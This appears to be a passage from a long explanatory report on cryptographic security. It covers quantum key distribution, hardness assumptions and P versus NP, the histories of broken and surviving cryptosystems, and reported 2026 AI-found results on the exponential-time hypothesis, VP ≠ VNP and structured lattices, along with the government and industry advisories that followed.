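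Yuen (2012) objected in *On the Foundations of Quantum Key Distribution* that defenders of QKD neglected the actual size of such numbers, and that this undermined their claims. The size matters because blind guessing finds a 128-bit key with a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, far below 10^-10. Ferradini and colleagues respond to several criticisms of the definition and note that users can make ε as small as they like. The number of photons required grows slowly as ε shrinks.

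They also claim that computational security offers only asymptotic guarantees, which is too harsh, since concrete reductions give numbers too. QKD proofs replace the hardness assumption behind those numbers with other assumptions, which Ferradini and colleagues set out:

- Quantum theory is correct, and nobody can obtain information that it doesn't describe.
- The users have a public channel on which nobody can forge their messages undetected. One-time authentication can provide this, but the users then need a short shared secret before they start.
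- The random number generators, light sources, detectors and computers do what the protocol prescribes.
- Nothing leaves the users' laboratories except what they send deliberately.

Physicists often call QKD "unconditionally secure" in spite of this list, because the term concerns only the eavesdropper's computing power.

The assumption about detectors was false for some commercial equipment. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, tested systems from two companies, ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. They showed that an outsider could take control of the detectors in both and use this to obtain the entire secret key without leaving a trace. They told the companies before publishing. ID Quantique added countermeasures, and MagiQ said it had discontinued the model.

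Lydersen and colleagues regarded such attacks on QKD as a sign that the technology was maturing. They wanted engineers to remove the large flaws and theorists to include the small ones in their proofs, but this approach covers only the flaws that somebody has found.

### Proofs that do not trust the equipment

Device-independent QKD is a more radical answer. Users test the equipment by its behaviour and don't need to know how it works. *The ultimate physical limits of privacy* (Ekert and Renner, 2014) explains it with coins. The sender has two coins, A1 and A2, and the receiver has B1 and B2. In each round, they each toss one of their coins, chosen at random. The two tossed coins are supposed to land the same way up, unless they are A1 and B2, which must land opposite ways.

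No list of results written in advance can satisfy all of these conditions. If A1 matches B1, B1 matches A2, and A2 matches B2, then A1 must match B2, which breaks the last condition. Prewritten results therefore fail at least one of the four possible tests, or at least 25% of them on average.

As far as anybody knows, perfect coins of this kind don't exist, but measurements on entangled photons (pairs whose results are linked in a way that only quantum theory explains) fail only about 14.6% of the tests. If the failure rate is e, an eavesdropper can guess a particular result with probability at most (1 + 4e)/2, a limit that can be derived without quantum theory. At a failure rate of 25%, the limit is 1, so there is no protection. At 14.6% it is about 0.79, and the users can then combine many partly secret results into a key that is almost perfectly secret.

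So users could safely make keys even with devices that an enemy manufactured, provided the devices pass the test. But Ekert and Renner list several other requirements. The devices have to be isolated, because one that secretly broadcast its results by radio would still pass the test. Somebody trustworthy has to analyse the data, and nobody may alter the users' public messages. At least some of the users' choices must be beyond the enemy's control. And the users can't ignore rounds in which a device fails to respond, because the enemy could build a device to give no response whenever it would otherwise fail.

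Closing that last gap makes the experiments very difficult. Renner and Wolf (2023) report in *The debate over QKD* that the first demonstrations came in 2021 and that their performance was still far from practical.

### Whether to rely on quantum keys

The US National Security Agency (NSA) advises against QKD for systems that carry classified or otherwise sensitive government data. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* gave five reasons: QKD doesn't authenticate the sender, needs special equipment, often relies on trusted relay stations, is hard to validate, and makes it easier for an attacker to cut off communication. The agency preferred post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the NSA kept this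 position in October 2026 and added that the security of certified equipment can weaken once it is in use.

The French, German and Dutch security agencies (ANSSI, BSI and NLNCSA) and the Swedish Armed Forces reached a similar conclusion in January 2024. Their *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* accepts QKD only for niche uses and says that claims of "unconditional" security "can never apply to actual implementations". Commercial systems typically reach about 100 kilometres, and longer routes need relay stations that hold the keys and could expose them. The agencies also knew of no complete security proof, written up in one place, for a practically relevant protocol. They pointed to a protocol in commercial use that had lacked a sufficient proof and turned out to be insecure. Researchers have continued to work on such proofs, for example in *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical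 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026).

Their most damaging objection to any claim of protection against unlimited computing power is that QKD is far too slow to supply a one-time pad in most applications, because the pad uses up key as fast as users send data. Users therefore tend to put the quantum keys into an ordinary cipher with short keys, such as the widely used AES, which an enemy with unlimited computing power can break however good the keys are.

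Renner and Wolf think some of these objections are unfair and better hardware will meet most of the others. Authentication always requires a shared secret or a trusted third party, with or without quantum technology. Every kind of cryptography, including the one-time pad, can also leak information through its hardware. A circuit that adds a key bit to a message bit outputs 0 for both 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, but the two output voltages may differ slightly, and a precise enough measurement would then reveal the message.

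They concede that the implementation security of QKD is currently "bad" and that post-quantum cryptography does better. But they rate the underlying post-quantum protocols as "bad", because somebody could suddenly find a fast way to solve the hard problem the protocols rely on. An enemy who had stored encrypted messages could then read all of them. With QKD, breaking the authentication years later doesn't help, because the enemy would have had to interfere while the users were making the key.

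Recent events make this worry more pressing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, although the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In response, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster.

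For most users today the agencies have the better case, since real attacks target the equipment rather than the theorem. Renner and Wolf's argument is strongest for secrets that must last for decades, and even they recommend combining the two methods. The sender encrypts the message with post-quantum cryptography and then again with a one-time pad made from quantum keys, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. Terra Quantum, a company with a commercial interest in the matter, argues in *Applicability of QKD* (2023) that the two complement each other. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sees a possible role for QKD as an extra layer on direct links between two sites. But it warns in *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* that spending on QKD shouldn't come at the expense of defending against current attacks, the vast majority of which don't exploit weaknesses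 in cryptography.

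## Computational hardness: guarantees that depend on what nobody has proved

Banks, phones and web browsers protect long messages with keys of a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Shannon's theorem rules out perfect secrecy for any cipher whose key is shorter than the message, so nearly all encryption in use is only computationally secure.

Public-key encryption can't be unconditionally secure, even for one short message. The receiver's software runs a key generator on a random string to produce a public key and a matching secret key. An attacker with unlimited computing power can run the same generator on every possible string until it produces the published key, along with a secret key that works.

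### Easy to compute, hard to reverse

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplication seems to be one. A computer can multiply two 1,024-bit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product with any computer that exists. More precisely, a function f is one-way if it meets two conditions:

1. Some efficient algorithm computes f(x) for every input x. "Efficient" here means running in polynomial time.
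2. Suppose x is a random string of n bits and an efficient algorithm receives f(x). The probability that it finds any input with the same output is negligible, whichever efficient algorithm it is.

The second condition is about random inputs because people choose keys at random. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on most random ones. Suppose an attack recovers 99% of keys and no attack works on the rest. Breaking the cipher is still hard in the worst case, but the attack exposes almost every user's secrets.

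Factoring also has easy and hard cases. Half of all whole numbers are even, so they have 2 as an obvious factor. Designers deliberately use products of two large primes, which are among the hard cases. For some lattice problems, theorems such as Regev's show that a method for solving random cases could also be used to solve the hardest cases of a related problem, although with the enormous losses described earlier.

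Cryptographers have proved that one-way functions are necessary and sufficient for pseudorandom generators, digital signatures, and encrypting long messages with a short shared key, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

### The connection with P versus NP

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The P versus NP question, open since 1971, is whether the two classes are the same.

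Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying all possible groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

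Breaking a cipher is also a search for something that is easy to check. If P = NP, an efficient attacker can break any public-key encryption scheme:

1. The attacker asks whether any random string that starts with 0 makes the key generator produce the published key. This question is in NP, because running the generator on such a string confirms the answer.
2. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm can answer the question. If the answer is no, the string must start with 1.
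3. The attacker then asks about the second bit, the third, and so on. If the string has 256 bits, 256 questions are enough to find all of it.
4. Running the generator on this string produces a secret key that decrypts the messages.

If even one public-key scheme is secure against all efficient attackers, then P ≠ NP. Anyone who proved such security without a hardness assumption would also settle P versus NP and earn a million-dollar prize. A similar argument applies to signatures and to ciphers that protect long messages with short keys.

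A proof for a single key length, such as "breaking this 3,000-bit key takes at least 2^100 steps", wouldn't settle P versus NP, which is about how running times grow as inputs get longer. But nobody knows how to prove a statement like that either.

### Five possible worlds

Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't show that secure encryption exists. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, using a story about a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss with a problem he can't solve.

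| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but hard cases are difficult to find | Find a problem that is hard for Gauss, but only with about as much work as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Random cases of some NP problems are hard, but one-way functions don't exist | Set a problem that Gauss can't solve, but without knowing the answer either |
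| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Set a problem that Gauss can't solve and then reveal the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on a problem and its answer with another pupil, while Gauss listens to every word |

Encryption with short shared keys is possible only if we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, and public-key encryption is possible only in Cryptomania. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica, so we might still live in Heuristica or Pessiland, where both kinds of encryption fail.

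A proof that P = NP might not break anything in practice. If the best algorithm took n^100 steps, attacking a 128-bit key with it would take 128^100 = 2^700 steps, far more than trying all 2^128 keys would take. Fortnow notes that P = NP could come with an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, ordinary software might solve the cases we care about. Knodel (2026) likewise writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms* that the consequences of P = NP would depend on how efficiently people could solve the problems.

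Solving P versus NP would put encryption at risk only if the answer were P = NP and the proof led to a practical algorithm. Most experts expect P ≠ NP, and a proof of that wouldn't put any encryption at risk. Basu and Sabin (2026) missed this in their news article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, which reported that if AI solves P versus NP, "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk".

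### Why a proof is hard to find

A proof of P ≠ NP has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including very strange ones. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow describes a made-up method for finding groups of friends. It computes numbers called eigenvalues from the whole network and compares pairs of them at positions given by prime numbers. The method doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it along with infinitely many others.

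Theorists have also proved that some methods can't settle whether P equals NP. One is diagonalization, which goes through all the algorithms in some class and constructs a problem on which each of them makes at least one mistake. Standard versions of this argument would still work if every computer had an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers all questions of a certain type. But Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) explains that some oracles would make P equal to NP and others would make them different. An argument that works with every oracle therefore can't settle the question. Theorists call this barrier relativization.

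Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich discovered another barrier, natural proofs, in the 1990s. It concerns attempts to show that a problem needs large circuits, which are networks of simple AND, OR and NOT operations. A function of n bits has a table of 2^n answers, and many proofs of this kind use a property of such tables that meets three conditions:

- An algorithm can check fairly quickly whether a table has the property.
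- A good share of random tables have it.
- No function with a small circuit has it.

Cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits are pseudorandom, meaning that their tables look random to any efficient algorithm. An efficient algorithm could use a property that met all three conditions to distinguish these functions from truly random ones, because random tables often have the property and pseudorandom tables never do. So if strong pseudorandom functions exist, the most common way of proving that circuits must be large can't show that an NP problem needs large circuits, and therefore can't show that P ≠ NP. The barrier doesn't rule out other types of proof.

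### What AI systems proved in November 2026

Until recently, researchers had made little progress even on simpler versions of the question. One of these compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of them. These minus signs make a shortcut possible, so computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

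His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is about algebraic circuits, which use only addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of formulas that algebraic circuits of polynomial size can compute, with some limits on the formulas. VNP also allows huge sums of such formulas, and it includes the permanent. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts that for more than forty years, nobody could prove that the permanent of an n × n table needs more than about n² log n operations.

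On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP by its model Claude, and OpenAI released its own less than four hours later. Both came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size

2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))

where Ω stands for "at least some constant times". OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. He writes that both proofs use diagonalization, which should allow them to avoid the natural-proofs barrier.

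Suppose the constant in Anthropic's bound is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2. The bound is then n^2 for a table with 256 rows, n^3 for about 134 million rows, and n^4 for 2^64 rows. It eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, which is enough to prove the conjecture, but it grows slowly. For 256 rows it is only 65,536 operations, whereas the best known circuits need about 2^256.

On November 24 OpenAI also settled how fast anyone can multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes about n^3 steps. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered a method in October that takes about n^2.25, which Shpilka (2026) later explained in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The new 111-page paper, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI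 Claims, and Not 2*, shows that no method can have a smaller exponent, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Neither of these mathematical achievements proves that any cipher is secure. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains that an algebraic circuit has to produce the right formula for all numbers, while an ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way. An ordinary computer might therefore have shortcuts that no algebraic circuit can use. Fortnow confirms that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits, which is weaker than what P ≠ NP would normally require. The permanent is also hard for everyone, including the defender, whereas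 a cipher needs problems that are easy for whoever holds the key.

The matrix result is even further from cryptography, because it concerns a problem that everyone can solve quickly. For tables with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is a billion steps, about ten times the number of entries in one table. Cryptographers want attacks to take about 2^128 steps.

### Whether a proof of P ≠ NP is close

P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He is confident that P ≠ NP, but thinks there is no good approach to proving it. Aaronson, however, wrote after the November results that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". His confidence that P ≠ NP had fallen from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, and rose to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

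Fortnow's argument about the methods is good, since none of the new proofs deals with the full power of ordinary computation. His forecast is less convincing, because in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. But even if Aaronson is right about the timing, a proof that P ≠ NP would leave four of Impagliazzo's five worlds possible.

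### The argument from physics

Some people try to avoid unproven mathematics by appealing to energy. Schneier made a well-known version of this argument in his textbook *Applied Cryptography*. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23) and T is the temperature in kelvins. In deep space, at about 2.7 kelvins, that is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. If a computer counts through all 2^256 possible keys and erases one bit each time, it uses about 3 × 10^54 joules. The sun would take about 2.5 × 10^20 years to produce that much energy, or nearly 20 billion times the current age of the universe.

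The argument is much weaker for the 128-bit keys that many systems use. The same calculation gives about 9 × 10^15 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about 100 days, so Landauer's bound alone doesn't rule out a search of every key. Such a search remains impractical because real computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and testing a key takes more work than counting it.

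Even for 256-bit keys, Landauer's bound covers only computers that erase information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation reversibly, without erasing information, and the bound then sets no minimum energy per step. But a billion machines that each tested 10^18 keys per second would still need about 4 × 10^42 years to try every 256-bit key.

A quantum computer could also search in fewer steps. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm needs about the square root of the number of keys, or roughly 2^128 steps for a 256-bit key. At a billion steps per second, one machine would still need about 10^22 years. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better if testing a key reveals only whether it is the right one.

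Attackers may be able to learn about the key without trying every possibility. For example, a simple cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, according to a secret list. There are 26! possible lists, or about 4 × 10^26, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need almost 13 billion years to try them all. But people solve these ciphers with a pencil, as newspaper puzzles, because the letter that replaces a common letter such as E is just as common in the coded text. The search time, though calculated correctly, doesn't measure how long the cipher takes to solve.

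Physical limits apply to any intelligence, so they are a good reason to believe that nobody will ever find a random 256-bit key by exhaustive search. To conclude that the cipher is secure, we must also assume that every other method is slow, which is again a hardness assumption.

### Which assumptions can anyone test?

Since the assumptions can't yet be replaced with proofs, it matters how easily somebody could discover that one is false. In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed ranking them this way. To test the assumption that factoring is hard, anyone can multiply two random primes and publish the product as a challenge. If somebody posts the factors, a single multiplication confirms them, and repeated success on fresh challenges would refute the assumption. Naor called an assumption falsifiable if there is a public challenge of this kind, and graded these assumptions by how much work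 it takes to set the challenge and check the answer.

Some assumptions have no obvious challenge whose solution would refute them. Certain protocols assume that anyone who produces numbers related in a particular way must "know" the secret exponent that connects them. To refute this, a critic would need a program that produces such numbers and a proof that no method can extract the exponent from the program, which nobody can confirm with a quick calculation.

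Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai argued in 2016 that it isn't enough for an assumption to be falsifiable. Even the circular assumption Damgård warned about, that a system is secure, can be falsifiable, because somebody could win the security game against it. They wanted assumptions to be about problems, such as factoring, that make sense independently of the system being protected and have efficient ways to generate random cases and check solutions.

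They also distinguished concrete assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, from generic ones, such as the existence of some one-way function. A theorem that needs only a generic assumption is more robust, because it remains useful as long as any candidate function remains unbroken. But a product has to use a particular function, and its users lose their protection if that function is broken.

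Even a well-tested assumption may be false. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow named several strong assumptions that he thought researchers were unlikely to disprove soon. They included the unique games conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, and the strong exponential-time hypothesis. Ten years later, AI systems had proved the first and refuted the second.

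An unsolved challenge also shows only that nobody has announced a solution. Its value as evidence depends on how many capable people and machines have tried, and on whether they would publish a success. Some of the lattice problems behind new encryption standards had survived years of study before an AI system weakened them in November, though Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, saw no imminent danger to encryption in use. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of RESI's founders, said afterwards that cryptography can't rely solely on "the hope that our existing assumptions survive AI" (quoted in Knodel). He called for considerable resources to attack today's assumptions and look for more robust ones.

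## How hardness assumptions have stood up to attack

Since the 1970s, cryptographers have published systems that depend on hardness assumptions, and other cryptographers have tried to break them. Some systems were broken within a few years, while others have lasted almost fifty. Until recently, humans did nearly all the searching for new attacks.

### Systems that fell

| System | Published | Broken | Lasted | What the break took |
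|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle-Hellman encryption, strengthened version | 1978 | 1984 | 6 years | About an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer |
| RSA-129, a challenge with a 129-digit number | 1977 | 1994 | 17 years | Eight months on about 1,600 computers |
| Rainbow signatures, smallest version | 2005 | 2022 | 17 years | About 53 hours on a laptop |
| SIKE key exchange, smallest version | 2011 | 2022 | 11 years | About an hour on one processor core |

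Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based their encryption scheme on the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. If the list is 3, 5, 11, 14, 20 and the total is 30, the answer is 5 + 11 + 14. A list of a hundred numbers has 2^100 combinations, and a fast method that worked on every list would prove that P = NP.

The receiver has to be able to decrypt, so Merkle and Hellman started with lists of numbers for which the knapsack problem is easy and disguised them. In 1982 Adi Shamir showed that the disguise didn't work. Merkle then offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that applied the disguise repeatedly, and Ernest Brickell won the money two years later by breaking one with 40 layers. The knapsack problem is still hard in the worst case, but the users' keys weren't among the worst cases.

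Martin Gardner introduced RSA encryption to the public in *Scientific American* in August 1977. Readers could win $100 by decrypting a message, which required factoring a 129-digit number known as RSA-129. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 in 1994 and decrypted the message, "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage".

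Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years was already bad when he made it, so the factoring of RSA-129 shows much less progress than it seems to. In their 1978 paper, he and his colleagues gave a formula for the running time of the fastest factoring method they knew. For RSA-129 it gives about 6 × 10^17 steps, or 19,000 years at a million steps per second. The volunteers used the equivalent of about 5,000 years on a machine that executes a million instructions per second. A step isn't the same as an instruction, but these two figures are far closer to each other than either is to 40 quadrillion years, which shows how much an estimate in years depends on the attack it assumes.

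Rainbow and SIKE were both candidates in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for quantum-resistant cryptography, so experts had examined them closely. Ward Beullens broke Rainbow in February 2022, when it was a finalist. Rainbow's designers had added structure to an older signature scheme to make the keys and signatures smaller, and Beullens's attack did not break the older scheme.

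SIKE grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that made it useless. The attack used a theorem published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers followed. SIKE had survived for 11 years mainly because nobody had applied that theorem to it.

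After these breaks, RSA users could choose longer numbers, and Rainbow's designers could have enlarged its keys, although the scheme would have lost much of its appeal. Larger keys couldn't protect SIKE, because the attack broke even its largest version in less than a day.

### Systems that lasted

RSA is still in use after nearly fifty years. In 1978 its inventors recommended 200-digit numbers, and a team first factored one of that size in 2005. In 2020 another team factored a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time. A common RSA key today has 617 digits.

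Robert McEliece's 1978 encryption scheme has a similar record. Researchers broke its original key size in 2008, but three decades of better attacks had hardly changed how fast the work of breaking the scheme grows as keys get longer. AES dates from 1998, and the best published attack on its full 128-bit version takes about 2^126 steps instead of 2^128.

Elliptic curves looked just as secure. Neal Koblitz, later a critic of security proofs, and Victor Miller independently proposed using them for encryption in 1985. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key was thought to be about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key, so browsers, phones and cryptocurrencies adopted the curves. In four decades, nobody has published an attack that breaks a well-chosen 256-bit curve in far fewer than 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer.

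Counting the failures in a whole group of systems is a fairer test than picking out the survivors afterwards. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein did this for the 69 designs that NIST accepted into its competition in 2017. By 2023, researchers had found attacks that put about half of them below the lowest security level NIST would accept. Most of those designs failed early, so a system that has lasted ten years deserves more trust than a new one. However, Rainbow and SIKE were both more than ten years old when they were broken.

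### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026

The first major assumption refuted with AI concerned satisfiability, and users' encryption didn't depend on it. Satisfiability is a puzzle about switches that are either on or off. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 2 on, or switch 5 off, or switch 9 on", and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find a setting that satisfies every rule. There are 2^n settings for n switches, so a few hundred switches have more settings than the observable universe has atoms (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*).

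Some methods were faster than trying every setting, but they all still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo, who had described the five possible worlds, and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some number c greater than 1, every algorithm needs at least c^n steps on the hardest puzzles, apart from small ones. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if the fastest algorithm took, say, 2^√n steps.

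On October 26 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean. According to the headline of Самойлова (2026), *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, Anthropic's models reached the same result independently. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the outside review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许, Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof he received completely unreadable, so the reviewers rewrote it before publication.

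The new algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions in OpenAI's paper tries every setting, and so saves no time, unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches or rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The result still mattered to theorists because many theorems assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Those theorems remain valid, but they are no longer evidence that a problem is hard. The result also affected cryptography within weeks, when researchers used it to construct slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, at least for very large sizes. Anthropic then announced a separate, much larger improvement.

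### The lattice results of November 30

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy on graph paper but seems to be very hard in 500 dimensions. NIST's main quantum-resistant standards depend on problems of this kind. They are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures.

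The lattices in both standards are structured. The table of numbers that describes an unstructured lattice has no pattern, but theirs consists of square blocks in which the first row determines all the others. Each row shifts the previous one to the right by one place and changes the sign of the number that wraps around. If the first row is 3, 1, 4, 2, the next is −2, 3, 1, 4, then −4, −2, 3, 1, and so on.

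This saves a lot of space. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses a table with 512 rows and 512 columns, or 262,144 entries. The table is made of four blocks, each described by 256 numbers, so 1,024 numbers are enough to describe all of it. Designers knew that an attacker might exploit the pattern, but nobody had found a way to gain much from it.

Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a way in theory. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company shared drafts of its papers with the US government and outside cryptographers on November 16. Some of those cryptographers joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 academic and industry experts. The panel published its verdict on November 30, when the papers came out.

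According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new algorithm runs on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. For a fixed number of blocks with n rows each, it takes about

n^(C × log n)

steps, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. With logarithms to base 2, this is the same as 2^(C × (log n)²). An invented example shows how such an algorithm can be both much faster and much slower than an old one. Suppose that C is 20 and that the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps:

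| Rows per block (n) | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

In this example, the new attack is faster only when n is above about 6,400, where both attacks are infeasible. For blocks of 256 rows, the new attack takes 2^1,152 times as many steps as the old one.

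The real algorithm has the same problem. CIRG estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and quantum operations take much more resources than ordinary ones. NIST intends those versions to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key.

The standards also never use the sizes at which the algorithm does well. Blocks in ML-KEM and ML-DSA always have 256 rows, and the stronger versions have more blocks instead of bigger ones. The speed-up appears only as the blocks grow, and extra blocks make the algorithm slower.

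Asymptotic attacks call for the same caution as asymptotic security proofs. This attack shows that structured lattices get stronger much more slowly than people had thought as their blocks grow, but it doesn't make any key in use easier to break. The danger is that somebody will improve it. CIRG expects improvements soon, and considers it an open question whether they will make the standards easier to break. According to its announcement, quoted in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat. It still rates ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

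Unstructured lattices look better after this result, partly because they lack the block pattern that the new algorithm exploits. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, with or without a quantum computer, and three of its other papers strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" that such systems can resist quantum computers. They are slower and need more data than structured systems, and the older scheme that Rainbow's designers tried to improve on had the same drawbacks. In both cases, designers added structure for efficiency and an attacker later exploited it.

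### The warnings of December

Two days later, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Neither the agency nor the AI companies whose discoveries had prompted the call named the affected systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the call to the lattice papers, but the NSA was telling people to adopt the lattice standards, which would make little sense if those were the affected systems.

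In the advisory, the NSA told organisations to check for several older algorithms, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, but accepted RSA as a temporary solution. From these details, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be urgent only if quantum computers had also made a leap, which the agency did not mention.

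Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was less careful. He said that he had received a briefing and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He soon retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

On December 3 Google announced that from March 15, 2027, its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates that depend on an authority with a P-256 key. Certificates are the signed documents that browsers use to check a site's identity, and P-256 is the most common 256-bit curve for signing them. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) mentions "increased urgency" but no weakness in the curve. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) relayed a claim from "a reliable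 source" that P-256 was broken, but admitted that he didn't know the details and that they mattered. Cryptographers call a system "broken" if it is weaker than its designers intended, even if exploiting it is impractical.

The cryptographer Adam Back thought people were reading too much into the advisory. He pointed out that the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015 (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*). This is a good objection to treating the list as a clue, and it may explain Google's decision, but it doesn't explain the hurry. Valsorda observed that the NSA would now accept a widely available combination of old and new algorithms that it had always advised against.

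On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs won't remove them. The companies said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They didn't name any affected system, and they are keeping their methods secret.

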